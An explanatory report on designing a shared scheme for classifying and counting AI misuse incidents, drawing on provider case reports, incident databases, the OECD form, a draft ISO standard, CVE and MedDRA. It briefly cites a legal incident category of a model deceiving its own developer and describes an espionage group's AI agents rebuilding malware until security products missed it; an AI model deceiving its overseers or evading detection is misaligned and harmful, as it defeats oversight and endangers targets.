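# Building a Shared Classification Scheme for AI Misuse Incidents

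## AI misuse incidents and the two precedents for classifying them

An AI misuse incident is an event in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause or attempt harm. Examples include fraud run with a chatbot, fake sexual images of real people, covert political propaganda, and AI-assisted computer break-ins. AI companies publish accounts of the cases they find on their services, public databases collect cases from the news, and some governments now require companies to report the most serious incidents. Each group sorts cases in its own way, so nobody can combine or compare their counts. A shared classification scheme would give them common definitions, categories and counting rules. Software security already has such schemes in the CVE and CWE lists, and drug safety has one in the MedDRA vocabulary.

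### One scam, filed three ways

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fraud, which the company named Operation "Date Bait", that targeted men in Indonesia and was very likely run from Cambodia. The scammers bought social media ads for a dating and escort service called "Klub Romantis", using keywords such as "golf" and "yachts". The ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent targets to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT and automated software running on OpenAI's models continued the romantic conversations, then passed each man to a "mentor" who pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". After a larger final payment, which the scammers called the "kill", they blocked the victim. They also used ChatGPT for office work such as daily reports, which estimated the kill value of each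 target.

OpenAI filed all this as one case, labeled it a scam, and described it under four headings: actor, behavior, completions (what the users had the model produce) and impact. The impact entry is the least well supported. OpenAI's investigators thought the network was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, but they relied mainly on what the scammers had typed, which they could not verify.

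The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a public monitor of AI incidents in the news. Its entry for the same OpenAI report, *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026), is a single incident named after a different case, that of a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The dating scams appear only in the explanation of why the entry qualifies as an incident. The entry's harm types are human rights, psychological harm and public interest, but not financial harm, so a researcher who filtered the monitor for financial harm would not find this fraud. An AI model wrote the labels, and the OECD warns readers not to take them as its official views.

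The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit catalog, may have no entry for the operation. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists the 109 incidents that AIID added between February and April 2026, and none of the titles mentions "Date Bait". A similar entry, Incident 1589, suggests how AIID's editors would have recorded the operation. It covers a software platform that scam networks reportedly used, and it names the alleged developers (including OpenAI and Google), the alleged deployers, the harmed parties and the AI systems involved. The harmed parties include people whom traffickers forced to run the scams, and OpenAI's four headings have no obvious place for them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) shows that its investigators added a heading when they saw signs of forced labor in another Cambodian network.

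A regulator would probably have no file on "Date Bait". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the legal definitions. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". That means one of four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or injury
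- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

A romance scam is none of these, so it wouldn't qualify under New York's RAISE Act either, which uses the same definition. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include serious harm to property. A lawyer could argue that the victims' savings are property, though these men were in Indonesia, outside the EU. If the argument succeeded, the provider would have 15 days to report the incident.

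So OpenAI counts the same fraud as one case, the OECD mentions it only in passing under another incident, and a regulator most likely has no record of it.

### What the definition takes in

The word "deliberately" in the definition excludes many incidents in public databases. The AIID collects harms and near harms from AI of every sort, whether or not anyone intended them, so a robotaxi that drives into floodwater counts as an incident even though nobody misused it. Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. He put 27 under scams, impersonation and fraud. Another 18 involve robotaxis, robots and other machines in the physical world, and 19 are failures such as invented citations in court filings.

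The definition also requires that someone use an AI system, which leaves out most attacks on AI systems, and it includes attempts, on which existing definitions differ. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the EU define incidents by harm that has happened, while the AIID also accepts near harm. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. The refused request is a misuse incident under the definition used here, but it would not be enough on its own under a harm-based definition.

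### Five tools that people confuse

When people ask for a "classification" of AI misuse they may be asking for any of five tools, which answer different questions.

| Tool | Question it answers | What it would supply for "Date Bait" |
|---|---|---|
| Enumeration: a list that gives each individual thing a unique identifier | Which one is this, and is it already on the list? | One number that every organization uses for this operation |
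| Terminology: a controlled set of terms, arranged in levels | Which words do we record it in? | "Romance scam", picked from a fixed list, so that nobody writes "dating fraud" instead |
| Taxonomy: an arrangement of kinds according to a stated principle | What kind of thing is it, and what is it related to? | A place under fraud, beside investment scams |
| Reporting form: a set of data fields | Which facts must the reporter supply? | Accounts banned, models used, country, number of victims, money lost |
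| Severity score: a grade on a fixed scale | How bad is it? | A grade based on losses and number of victims |

An enumeration of incidents doesn't need a taxonomy, and several taxonomies can use the same enumeration. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how language models sort the AIID's incident reports along five taxonomies. If one turned out badly, MIT could drop it without changing the incident numbers. The AIID itself hosts several taxonomies, on the view that reasonable people can classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues say that nobody has applied any of the AIID's taxonomies to the whole database.

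Shared codes work less well without a common identifier for each case. Suppose OpenAI and a messaging company both code a case as "romance scam". Without a common identifier, nobody can tell whether they recorded two scams or different parts of the same one, so any total based on their codes may count one scam twice.

Two companies can fill in the same reporting form and still produce data that nobody can compare. Unless the form uses standard terms, one company will enter "financial loss" in a box marked "harm" and the other will enter "fraud". Lawmakers tend to build severity into the definition of an incident instead of scoring it. The EU's rules give a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious incidents. These deadlines rank incidents by urgency but don't give analysts a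 scale for comparing two frauds.

### CVE and CWE

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) began as a fix for a naming problem. In the 1990s, every security company and response team had its own names for vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers can exploit. One flaw was in phf, a phone-book script that came with early web servers. One scanner vendor listed it as "http-cgi-phf", while the CERT Coordination Center, a response team, listed it under advisory CA-96.06. A customer with two scanners had no easy way to tell whether both checked for the same flaws.

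David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, proposed a common list in January 1999. MITRE launched it that September with 321 entries. The phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067. The identifier consists of a year and a serial number and deliberately omits the flaw's type and severity. Software makers now cite CVE numbers in their security notices, scanners report them, and government agencies use them to tell departments what to patch. The list passed 300,000 records in 2025, including more than 40,000 added that year.

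With so many entries on the list, people soon wanted to know what kinds of mistake lay behind them. MITRE's analysts had been grouping CVE entries by type for their own use, and people testing tools that search source code for errors needed common terms for what those tools could find. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) grew out of that work in 2006. Despite its name, it is mostly a taxonomy. CWE-79, for example, is cross-site scripting, in which a website passes an attacker's code to other visitors' browsers, and thousands of CVE records point to it. CWE now describes more than 900 types of weakness, at several levels of detail. Developers, toolmakers and the analysts who annotate CVE records all use it.

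A separate system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. An analyst can revise the score or correct the weakness type without changing the identifier. This separation is perhaps the most useful feature a misuse scheme could copy.

The naming problem of the 1990s has already returned with AI misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes a Russian espionage group under the in-house label GTG-20006. Anthropic considers its attribution consistent with public reporting on a group called Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft had already reported on one of the methods involved, hijacking hotel WiFi to deliver malware, which it called "CaptiveCrunch". Readers have to work out from the prose how a group, a method and a set of banned accounts are related.

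### MedDRA

Before the late 1990s, regulators and drug companies in the United States, Europe and Japan used different terminologies to code reports of adverse events. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence in a patient who has taken a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. A company selling a drug in all three regions had to translate its reports from one terminology to another, which took work and lost detail, and regulators could not easily compare their figures with those of foreign regulators.

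MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, is an international terminology released in 1999. The International Conference on Harmonisation, where regulators and drug makers agree on technical rules, based it on a terminology that the British regulator had developed. If a patient writes that "my head was pounding all night", coders in any country should pick the same term for headache. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan use MedDRA, as do drug companies and researchers in many other countries. Its most detailed level has more than 80,000 terms, which are grouped into broader ones.

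Case numbers and seriousness are recorded separately from MedDRA terms. The organization that handles each report assigns its case number, and a separate field on the form records whether the event was serious, for instance because the patient died or went to hospital.

A good vocabulary doesn't make people report incidents, either. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) reviewed incident reporting in several industries and concluded that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They saw the same lack of comparability in AI, where two public collections, the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, had each developed their own classification.

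### An adversary, and evidence that outsiders cannot see

Both precedents classify things that are fairly stable. CVE lists software vulnerabilities rather than the attacks that exploit them. A vulnerability is in the code, so anyone with a copy of the software can test for it, and two researchers who disagree about whether they have found the same flaw can check the code. Flaws in online services are harder for outsiders to inspect. An adverse event happens to a patient, who normally has no reason to hide it and whom a doctor can examine. The cause may be uncertain, but nobody involved is changing the symptoms to avoid classification.

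People who misuse AI do something similar. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware and, if so, modify and rebuild it until none did. A category based on that group's tools could be out of date before anyone used it. Scammers adapt more simply, by changing the story. The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July 2026 ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police schemes at the same time, often blending them, and OpenAI's investigators routinely see groups move from one type of scheme to another.

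The other difficulty is that the evidence consists largely of conversations stored on a company's servers. Anthropic says on its page about its *Threat Intelligence* team that its staff detect and investigate suspicious activity, work out who is responsible where they can, ban the accounts, and share what they learned "when relevant". An outsider who doubts that a case was espionage, or that it was one operation and not three, cannot check the logs.

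Even the company whose model was misused sees only part of an incident. OpenAI could read what the "Date Bait" scammers typed into ChatGPT, but the payments went through banks and digital wallets. After a lead from WhatsApp, it began investigating the network it described in July. OpenAI also notes that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that some actors use several companies' AI models in the same operation.

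The published cases are not a fair sample either. Anthropic chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and novel, and it states that they are not typical misuse. The public databases have a different bias. Dixon and Frase counted 547 incidents in the AI Incident Database in September 2023, and its numbering had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. This increase does not mean that harm tripled. Atherton warns that clusters in the list partly reflect what the editors were researching at the time. For example, the batch from May to July 2026 contains many incidents from Kosovo because he searched for them.

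Organizations can still share an identifier or a vocabulary. Two of them can give a published case the same number without seeing each other's logs. But they can't settle a disagreement by examining the incident itself, the way CVE users can examine a vulnerability. MedDRA is the closer model in this respect, since its coders also work from other people's accounts of events that nobody can repeat. Drug-safety staff, however, can ask the doctor who sent the report for more information. People classifying AI misuse would have to ask the provider, which has already decided how much to publish.

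## What existing schemes record about an incident

A classification scheme for incidents is a set of questions that a coder (the person or AI model that assigns categories) answers about every case. Each independent question, such as who acted or what harm followed, is a facet. The AI Incident Database hosts three of the four main schemes for AI incidents today. The fourth is a reporting form from the OECD that a standards committee is turning into an international standard. All four cover every kind of AI incident, and they are weakest on who did it and what they wanted, the questions an analyst of misuse would ask first.

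### Harm and its link to AI

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, built its scheme around harm. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) requires four elements for an AI harm: an entity, such as a person or company; a harm that it suffered or could well have suffered; an AI system; and a direct link between the harm and that system's behavior.

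They then divide harms into tangible ones, which a third party can observe and verify, and intangible ones, which nobody can observe directly. A broken arm or a lost income is tangible, while psychological harm and a damaged reputation are intangible. Hoffmann and Frase expect more consistent data on tangible harms because reasonable people often disagree about whether an intangible harm happened at all. Money lost to a scam is tangible, but the distress of a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude of her is not, so an analyst who counted only tangible harms would leave out most sexual-image abuse.

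CSET's requirement of a direct link is a bigger problem, because it counts a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behavior. "Date Bait", the romance scam described earlier, may fail this test. The scammers had ChatGPT write flirtatious messages, but their staff could have written similar ones by hand. On a strict reading, the men's losses are not AI harm, although the operation is plainly a misuse incident. A more lenient coder would include it because an AI did write these messages. A misuse scheme would do better to include the case and record separately how much the AI contributed.

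CSET's coders also noted the sector, the AI's level of autonomy and the basis of any discrimination, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. Those fields suit a crashed robotaxi or a biased hiring tool better than a scam. The OECD counted 70 criteria in the taxonomy, and two people coded each incident independently. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped. That is roughly a sixth of the incidents now in the database.

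### Technical failure

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) is for people who want to know why a system failed. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) defines its three facets as the system's purpose, the technologies it used and the technical cause of its failure. The coder marks each label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if it is only likely.

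Pittaras and McGregor's worked example is a Facebook post in which a Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook translated it as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The goal, translation, was clear from news reports. To work out the rest, a coder looks up earlier incidents involving translation systems and asks what experts know about such systems. This led to labels such as "neural network" for the technology and "limited training data" for the cause. When they tried the taxonomy on about 12% of the database, "known" and "potential" labels were about equally common.

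A misuse scheme should copy that marker. Outsiders rarely see a company's logs, so a coder could enter "espionage" as potential and upgrade it if better evidence came out. GMF's facets are less useful, because most misuse involves no system failure. When a fraudster clones a voice, the cloning software works as intended, so the coder has no failure to enter. Even the "goal" facet records the system's purpose, not the user's.

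According to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), the database's founders needed a name in 2018 for the entries in what was then a spreadsheet. They rejected "accidents, failures, malfunctions" because those terms did not cover intended harms.

### Intent

The MIT scheme has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy has separate fields for the entity that mainly caused the problem (human, AI or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after the system's release. The domain taxonomy sorts cases into seven subject areas, one of which is "Malicious actors & misuse", and 23 subdomains. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page shows how an automated process classified 988 incidents under the scheme.

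Counting misuse with these labels gives a different total for each facet. The process marked 416 incidents as intentional but put only 283 in the misuse domain, so at least 133 intentional incidents are outside that domain. Part of the gap comes from the definition of "intentional", which covers any expected result of pursuing a goal, including a company's decision to program a system to show bias.

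The entity field doesn't resolve this either. Coders listed a human as the main cause in only 281 cases, so at least 127 incidents must be coded both "intentional" and "AI". In a voice-cloning fraud, a person chose the victim and the AI produced the voice, so a coder could justify choosing either one.

Of the 283 incidents in the misuse domain, 193 are in a subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, 84 are in one for disinformation, surveillance and influence, and six are in one for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The fraud subdomain also includes plagiarism and "humiliating or sexual imagery", so it groups a student who cheats on an essay with a gang that steals from pension accounts. Sexual images could equally go in a different domain, under "exposure to toxic content", whose definition mentions pornography and child sexual abuse material.

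The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts incidents by MIT's own two taxonomies and by ten types of harm that it adapted from CSET's work, apparently because MIT found its own taxonomies insufficient.

### The OECD form and the draft ISO standard

The OECD's scheme is a form that a regulator, a company or a victim could fill in. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AIID, the OECD's incident monitor, its portal for product recalls and its framework for classifying AI systems. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 others.

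Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description
- the AI system's relation to the incident
- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The date, the country, the affected groups and the size of the loss are all optional.

This form records little about misuse. One option for the AI system's relation to the incident is "overreliance and intentional misuse", and its examples are a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool and somebody who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. For an analyst of misuse, these cases have almost nothing in common. A separate checkbox records use in an "unintended/wrongful way", but it is optional and also covers honest mistakes. The form has fields for the submitter, the developer, the deployer and the people affected, but none for the person who misused the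 system. A government that collected only the mandatory fields would have to read every description to count its misuse incidents.

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made a similar complaint about attacks on AI systems. They argued that an incident with an attacker calls for different information from other incidents, and proposed a separate taxonomy. Their argument also applies to misuse incidents.

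The OECD form is now the basis of a draft standard, ISO/IEC 25870. The proposal, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, gives the aim as agreeing on a format before countries develop incompatible ones, which would be harder to align later. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* (2026), by the project editor, Garris, reports that the draft had 36 data elements in five categories, the largest of which describes the incident and its harm. Garris has compared the draft with other reporting systems, including CVE and the US drug regulator's forms for medical products.

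The draft could cover failed attempts at misuse, because it defines an incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm" and includes near misses. The OECD form also accepts events that could plausibly have led to harm, but labels them hazards rather than incidents. The draft requires a weaker link between the AI and the harm than CSET does, because it leaves proof of cause and effect to the authorities, and "Date Bait" would easily meet that requirement.

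The standard might also inherit the OECD framework's weakness of combining "overreliance and intentional misuse" in one option, because Garris gives compatibility with that framework as a guiding principle. The standard will not specify when to report an incident, who should report it or where the report should go, so two countries could adopt all 36 elements and still collect very different sets of cases.

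In June 2026, ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, the start of drafting, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. The text has to go through a committee draft, a draft standard and a final draft before publication. Garris gives October 19, 2027 as the target publication date.

### Why the AI Incident Database keeps several taxonomies

The AIID has not made any one of these schemes official. McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the database does not claim to be the one authoritative account of any incident. It attaches many news reports to the same case because they may disagree, and it accepts several taxonomies for the same reason. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) adds that different taxonomies serve different research goals. GMF helps an engineer find past failures of translation systems, and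 CSET's taxonomy helps a policy analyst count injuries.

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between conflicting definitions of an incident and conflicting taxonomies. One database can hold conflicting taxonomies, but conflicting definitions cause friction and eventually have to be reconciled, because a legal definition determines who must report.

An analyst who wanted to know how often AI-assisted fraud led to a verified financial loss would need MIT's labels to find the frauds and CSET's to find the losses. At most about 300 incidents have a CSET label, so she could answer the question only for that part of the database. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* makes each contributor responsible for its own taxonomy, and CSET's coverage stopped growing when CSET stopped annotating.

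The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) seems to respond to that experience. It appears on a test copy of the database's website, so it may not be in force. It sets out seven principles for new taxonomies:

- The taxonomy should fit incidents in the database and not largely duplicate an existing taxonomy.
- Its makers should have relevant expertise and document how they developed the categories.
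- Definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, and the number of categories should be reasonable.
- Categories should be neutral and should not blame the parties involved.
- The database prefers contributors who will maintain the taxonomy, keep applying it to new incidents and have already applied it to the existing ones.
- The license should allow free reuse.
- The format should be machine-readable, with a unique identifier for each category and, ideally, a mapping to other major taxonomies.

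A misuse scheme could meet most of these rules, but the one against blame would be difficult. Calling an event misuse means accusing somebody of intending harm, however neutral the wording. A scheme can at best label the misuse "alleged" or "potential", much as the database's editors already write of "alleged" developers and deployers.

### What researchers found when they coded misuse

Researchers have also built taxonomies to answer particular questions. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google DeepMind and two other Google groups, covers only misuse. It analyzes about 200 incidents reported between January 2023 and March 2024 and classifies the tactics people used. It also considers their possible motives, but in the terms used here it is mainly a taxonomy of methods. It is now dated, because its sample ends well before cases such as the Russian espionage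 group that used AI agents.

A larger, broader study followed a year later. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) combined the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. It left out the OECD's monitor because software selects the entries and the monitor uses a wider definition of an incident.

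For each incident, the researchers recorded the type of output (such as text or video), up to two groups that suffered, up to two harms, and every "failure mode" that contributed. They started from earlier taxonomies and revised the categories as they read, ending with 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 failure modes in four categories. Two of the researchers practiced together on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

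Malicious use was the most common failure mode, contributing to 198 incidents, or about 40%. The next most common was the problematic collection and use of data, with 86. Malicious use led for images, video, audio and mixed outputs, while invented facts were common in text. Most incidents hurt someone who had not used the AI, such as a person who appeared in a fake video. Harms to autonomy were the most common category, and in all but one of those cases the victim had not used the AI.

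An earlier study by Velázquez and others, which covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, found nearly the reverse: most incidents harmed the person using the system, and most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues think generative AI explains the difference. It probably explains some of it, but the studies also used different samples, and Velázquez's team used language models to code the incidents. The 40% figure also covers only incidents recorded in two public databases. Li and colleagues warn that sensational topics such as deepfakes may be overreported, and that databases built around single events miss harms that accumulate slowly.

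The study is even more useful as a test of the categories. "Malicious use" is a single entry that covers disinformation, fraud, defamation, sexual images and security threats. A reader has to look at the harm column to see what kind of misuse took place, and that column lists methods, such as "impersonation/identity theft", as well as harms. As a result, companies that lost money to fake recordings of their executives appear among the harms to autonomy, while other deepfake scams appear among the financial harms. Each incident could have two harms, so some frauds may appear in both places, and nobody could count the frauds from the category totals.

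The study's rule for missing information would also distort misuse counts. When the coders could not tell whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot convinced a woman to have her dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. Under the same rule, a scam with an unknown result would be counted as successful.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts a random sample of 200 AIID incidents by how the harm came about. Its categories include misuse, defined as harmful use against the developer's intentions, and "harm by design", in which the developer built the system to do harm. An app made for undressing people in photos is an example of harm by design. In 48 of the incidents, Hoffmann could not tell which of the two applied because the reports did not identify the AI system.

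The distinction matters to Hoffmann because it shows whether prevention should target the developer or the user. But it doesn't have to determine what counts as misuse. Someone who uses such an app on a photo of a classmate is deliberately using AI to cause harm, whatever the developer intended. If the type of tool were recorded as a detail of each incident, and "unknown" were allowed, a researcher could count all 48 incidents now and sort them by type later.

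### Why a single list fails

A caller might clone a chief executive's voice and persuade an employee to transfer money. "Fraud" describes the caller's aim, "voice cloning" the method and "financial loss" the harm. If all three labels are on one list and coders may pick only one, three coders can correctly choose three different labels, and the total for fraud then depends on which label coders tend to choose.

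Letting coders pick several labels helps, but it doesn't show why a label is missing. If an incident is labeled "fraud" and has no method label, a reader can't tell whether the coder found no AI technique worth naming, couldn't identify it, or never considered the question. If the scheme requires a separate answer for method, coders can record "unknown" and analysts can count those cases.

Another option is to create combined categories such as "voice-cloning fraud with financial loss". Covering every combination of ten aims, ten methods and eight harms would require 800 such categories. Treating aim, method and harm as separate facets requires only 28 terms, which can express the same 800 combinations. Adding a new method then requires one new term instead of 80 new categories.

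The table applies three of the schemes to "Date Bait". The codes are illustrative, based on the published definitions, and do not come from the organizations that run the schemes.

| Scheme | Codes for "Date Bait" | What the codes leave out |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal: conversation (known). Technology: transformer neural network (known). Failure cause: none fits | The scammers, their aim, the victims and the losses |
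| MIT causal and domain taxonomies | Human; intentional; after release; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | The romance story, the victims and whether anyone paid |
| OECD form, multiple-choice fields | Overreliance and intentional misuse; economic and psychological harm; consumers affected; chatbot | The scammers and their aim, except in the free-text description |

All three entries are correct, but even by combining them a researcher could not find out how many romance scams used AI to write the messages, or how many of those scams took money.

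### A minimal set of facets

The seven facets below would cover what the existing schemes leave out. They combine those schemes with the headings in OpenAI's case reports, and no organization uses them in this form. The last column fills in each facet for "Date Bait", using GMF's markers.

| Facet | Question | "Date Bait" |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who misused the AI? | Organized scam network, very likely in Cambodia (potential) |
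| Aim | What did they want? | Money (known) |
| Method | How did they go about it? | Romance scam with escalating payments (known) |
| AI contribution | What did the AI do for them? | Wrote and automated messages; drafted office reports (known) |
| Target | Whom or what did they go after? | Men in Indonesia (known) |
| Harm | What kind of damage followed? | Financial loss (potential) |
| Outcome | How far did it get? | Carried out, perhaps with hundreds of victims a month (potential) |

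Most of these fields have a precedent. The OECD form and the Carnegie Mellon study both record who was harmed, CSET and the OECD list harms, and Google DeepMind's taxonomy covers methods. Actor and aim have the weakest precedents because they are of little use in schemes that also cover accidents.

Aim and harm are separate facets because the aim doesn't always predict the harm. Fraud normally leads to financial loss, but extortion can cause other kinds of harm. A person who threatens to publish a fake nude wants money, but the victim suffers even if she never pays. If a model refuses to help with a scam, there is an aim and perhaps a method, but no harm. A separate outcome facet lets the coder enter "refused" instead of imagining the worst case.

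Separate facets also help because evidence about an incident is often scattered across organizations. For "Date Bait", OpenAI has good evidence of the method and what the AI contributed, while a bank could confirm the losses without knowing that any AI was involved. Each could fill in the facets it has evidence for and mark the others unknown, and a shared identifier would link the two records.

The main argument against facets is that answering seven questions takes more work than answering one, and the question about aim requires a judgment about someone's state of mind. CSET's experience is a reason to keep the set small and not add fields just because they might be interesting. Dividing the criteria into mandatory and optional, as the OECD does, would also help. Method and AI contribution could be mandatory for a provider, which has the conversations, but harm would have to be optional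 because the provider would be guessing at losses it cannot see.

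## What counts as one incident

Suppose one operator opens 40 accounts with three AI providers and uses them to defraud 500 people. Analysts would record one incident if they count operations, three if they count each provider's case separately, 40 if they count accounts, and 500 if they count victims. All four totals are correct, and they differ even before anyone assigns the incidents to categories.

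Companies already count in different units. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and called them cases. OpenAI counts networks, and had disrupted more than 40 between early 2024 and October 2025, according to WPTV, a Florida television station. These figures don't show which company has more misuse, because one network can include many accounts. Anthropic's figure also covers only cyber activity, and only the bans with enough detail to analyze.

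The choice of unit can also reverse a trend. In the table, the operator with 40 accounts is active in the first year. In the second year, 20 operators each use one account to defraud ten people.

| Unit | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | 1 | 20 | 20 times as many |
| Provider's case | 3 | 20 | Almost 7 times as many |
| Account | 40 | 20 | Down by half |
| Victim | 500 | 200 | Down 60% |

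The share of each type of misuse also depends on whether incidents are counted by operation or by account. Suppose that in one year, a single fraud operation uses 40 accounts, and ten students each use one account to make a fake nude of a classmate. Fraud would be one of 11 operations but 40 of 50 accounts.

A company staffing an enforcement team needs to know how many accounts it will have to review, while a police force cares more about victims. For a shared scheme, the operation is probably the best unit to count, because its record can include the numbers of accounts and victims. A list of 40 banned accounts, by contrast, doesn't show how many operators were behind them.

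Investigators would then have to decide where one operation ends and another begins. "Date Bait" involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, one customer whose own software ran on OpenAI's models, and two fake dating platforms. The Cambodian network that OpenAI described in July 2026 ran four kinds of scam, so an analyst counting by type of scam would record four incidents.

### How CVE counts flaws

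The people who run CVE have faced the same problem with software flaws. MITRE's *CVE Abstraction Content Decisions* (2005), a draft guide for analysts, describes an invented program with five flaws. Three are buffer overflows, in which too much input overruns the memory reserved for it, and two allow SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. The flaws occur across two versions of the program and three input fields.

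An analyst could reasonably give the five flaws a single identifier because they arrived in one report. Splitting them by type alone or by version alone would give two identifiers, splitting by input field would give three, and counting each flaw separately would give five. MITRE's rules at the time required splitting by both type and version, which gave four.

Working out the type of each flaw took a lot of research, and security specialists had never agreed whether "type" meant the cause, the impact or the method of attack. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security, proposed the simpler test of whether developers can fix each flaw independently of the others. HSSEDI expected the change to cut processing time by about 10%.

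That test is now part of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on August 25, 2026. A numbering authority is an organization, often a software maker, that the program allows to assign identifiers. The main counting rules are:

- Flaws that developers can fix independently get separate identifiers. If the authority isn't sure, it should assign only one.
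- If one flaw occurs only when another does, the two get one identifier.
- If several products are vulnerable because they share the same code, one identifier covers them all. If they don't share it, or the authority isn't sure, it should assign separate ones.

The two defaults for uncertain cases are opposites, and either can produce mistakes. HSSEDI warned that duplicate identifiers make security teams spend time on flaws they have already dealt with, and then more time updating their products when the duplicates are merged.

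Several rules are meant to prevent duplicates. The authority with the most appropriate scope, often the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Authorities should also ask anyone requesting an identifier whether they have already requested one elsewhere.

If two records describe the same flaw, an authority can merge them. It should consider when each record came out and how widely people use it when choosing which one to keep. It must mark the other as rejected and explain why, so that anyone who looks up the old number can find out what happened. An authority can also split a record that covers two flaws.

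People can still disagree about how to apply these rules. Semgrep, a security company, complained in *The CVE program's new rules* that an earlier version was ambiguous about flaws in protocols and in components that other software depends on. Under the current rules, authorities are expected to use their judgment about how many identifiers to assign.

### Which of these rules fit misuse campaigns

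The rule on shared code fits best. A flaw in a software library gets one identifier however many products include it, and an operation should likewise get one however many providers' models it uses. The rule would apply often, because OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of cases in which the same group appeared to use several companies' models. Under this rule, the operator with 40 accounts counts as one incident, not three.

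The rule on interdependent flaws also works. In "Date Bait", the ads, the chatbot receptionist and the "mentors" were stages of a single fraud, and none of them would have earned much alone, so they belong in one record.

The test of independent fixing is harder to apply. The closest equivalent is to ask whether investigators could stop one activity without stopping the other. Asking this about accounts would give 40 incidents, since banning one leaves the other 39 running. Asking it about people doesn't always help either. Anthropic found several clusters of suspected affiliates of the hacking collective ShinyHunters, each apparently with its own tools and ways of working. Stopping one cluster might not have stopped the others, but Anthropic judged that they were all part of the same operation.

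A developer can fix one flaw and check whether the other is still there, but nobody can do the same with a criminal network. A more practical test would be common control, which treats two sets of activity as the same operation if the same people direct them or share the proceeds. Investigators could look for shared staff, payment accounts or websites. The Cambodian network with four kinds of scam counts as one incident under this test. ShinyHunters would remain a difficult case, because an AI company may not be able to see who gives the orders or how the affiliates divide the money.

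When two providers can't tell whether they have found the same operator, they should keep separate records and link them as "possibly the same". Merging the records later would be fairly easy, but undoing a mistaken merge would mean working out which accounts and victims belonged to which operator. The incident total would start too high, though, and fall as providers merged records.

Banned users also come back. OpenAI's 2025 report describes the return of an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. CVE faces a similar problem when a developer only partly fixes a flaw, and it lets the authority assign a new identifier or keep the old one. The same freedom in a misuse scheme would make counts hard to compare, because a company that numbered every return would appear to have more misuse than one that didn't. The scheme could instead set a fixed gap, such as six months without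 known activity, after which a return counts as a new incident. Any such figure is arbitrary, but CVE has used one too. According to HSSEDI, CVE analysts in 2016 treated everything one person disclosed within 48 hours as a single disclosure.

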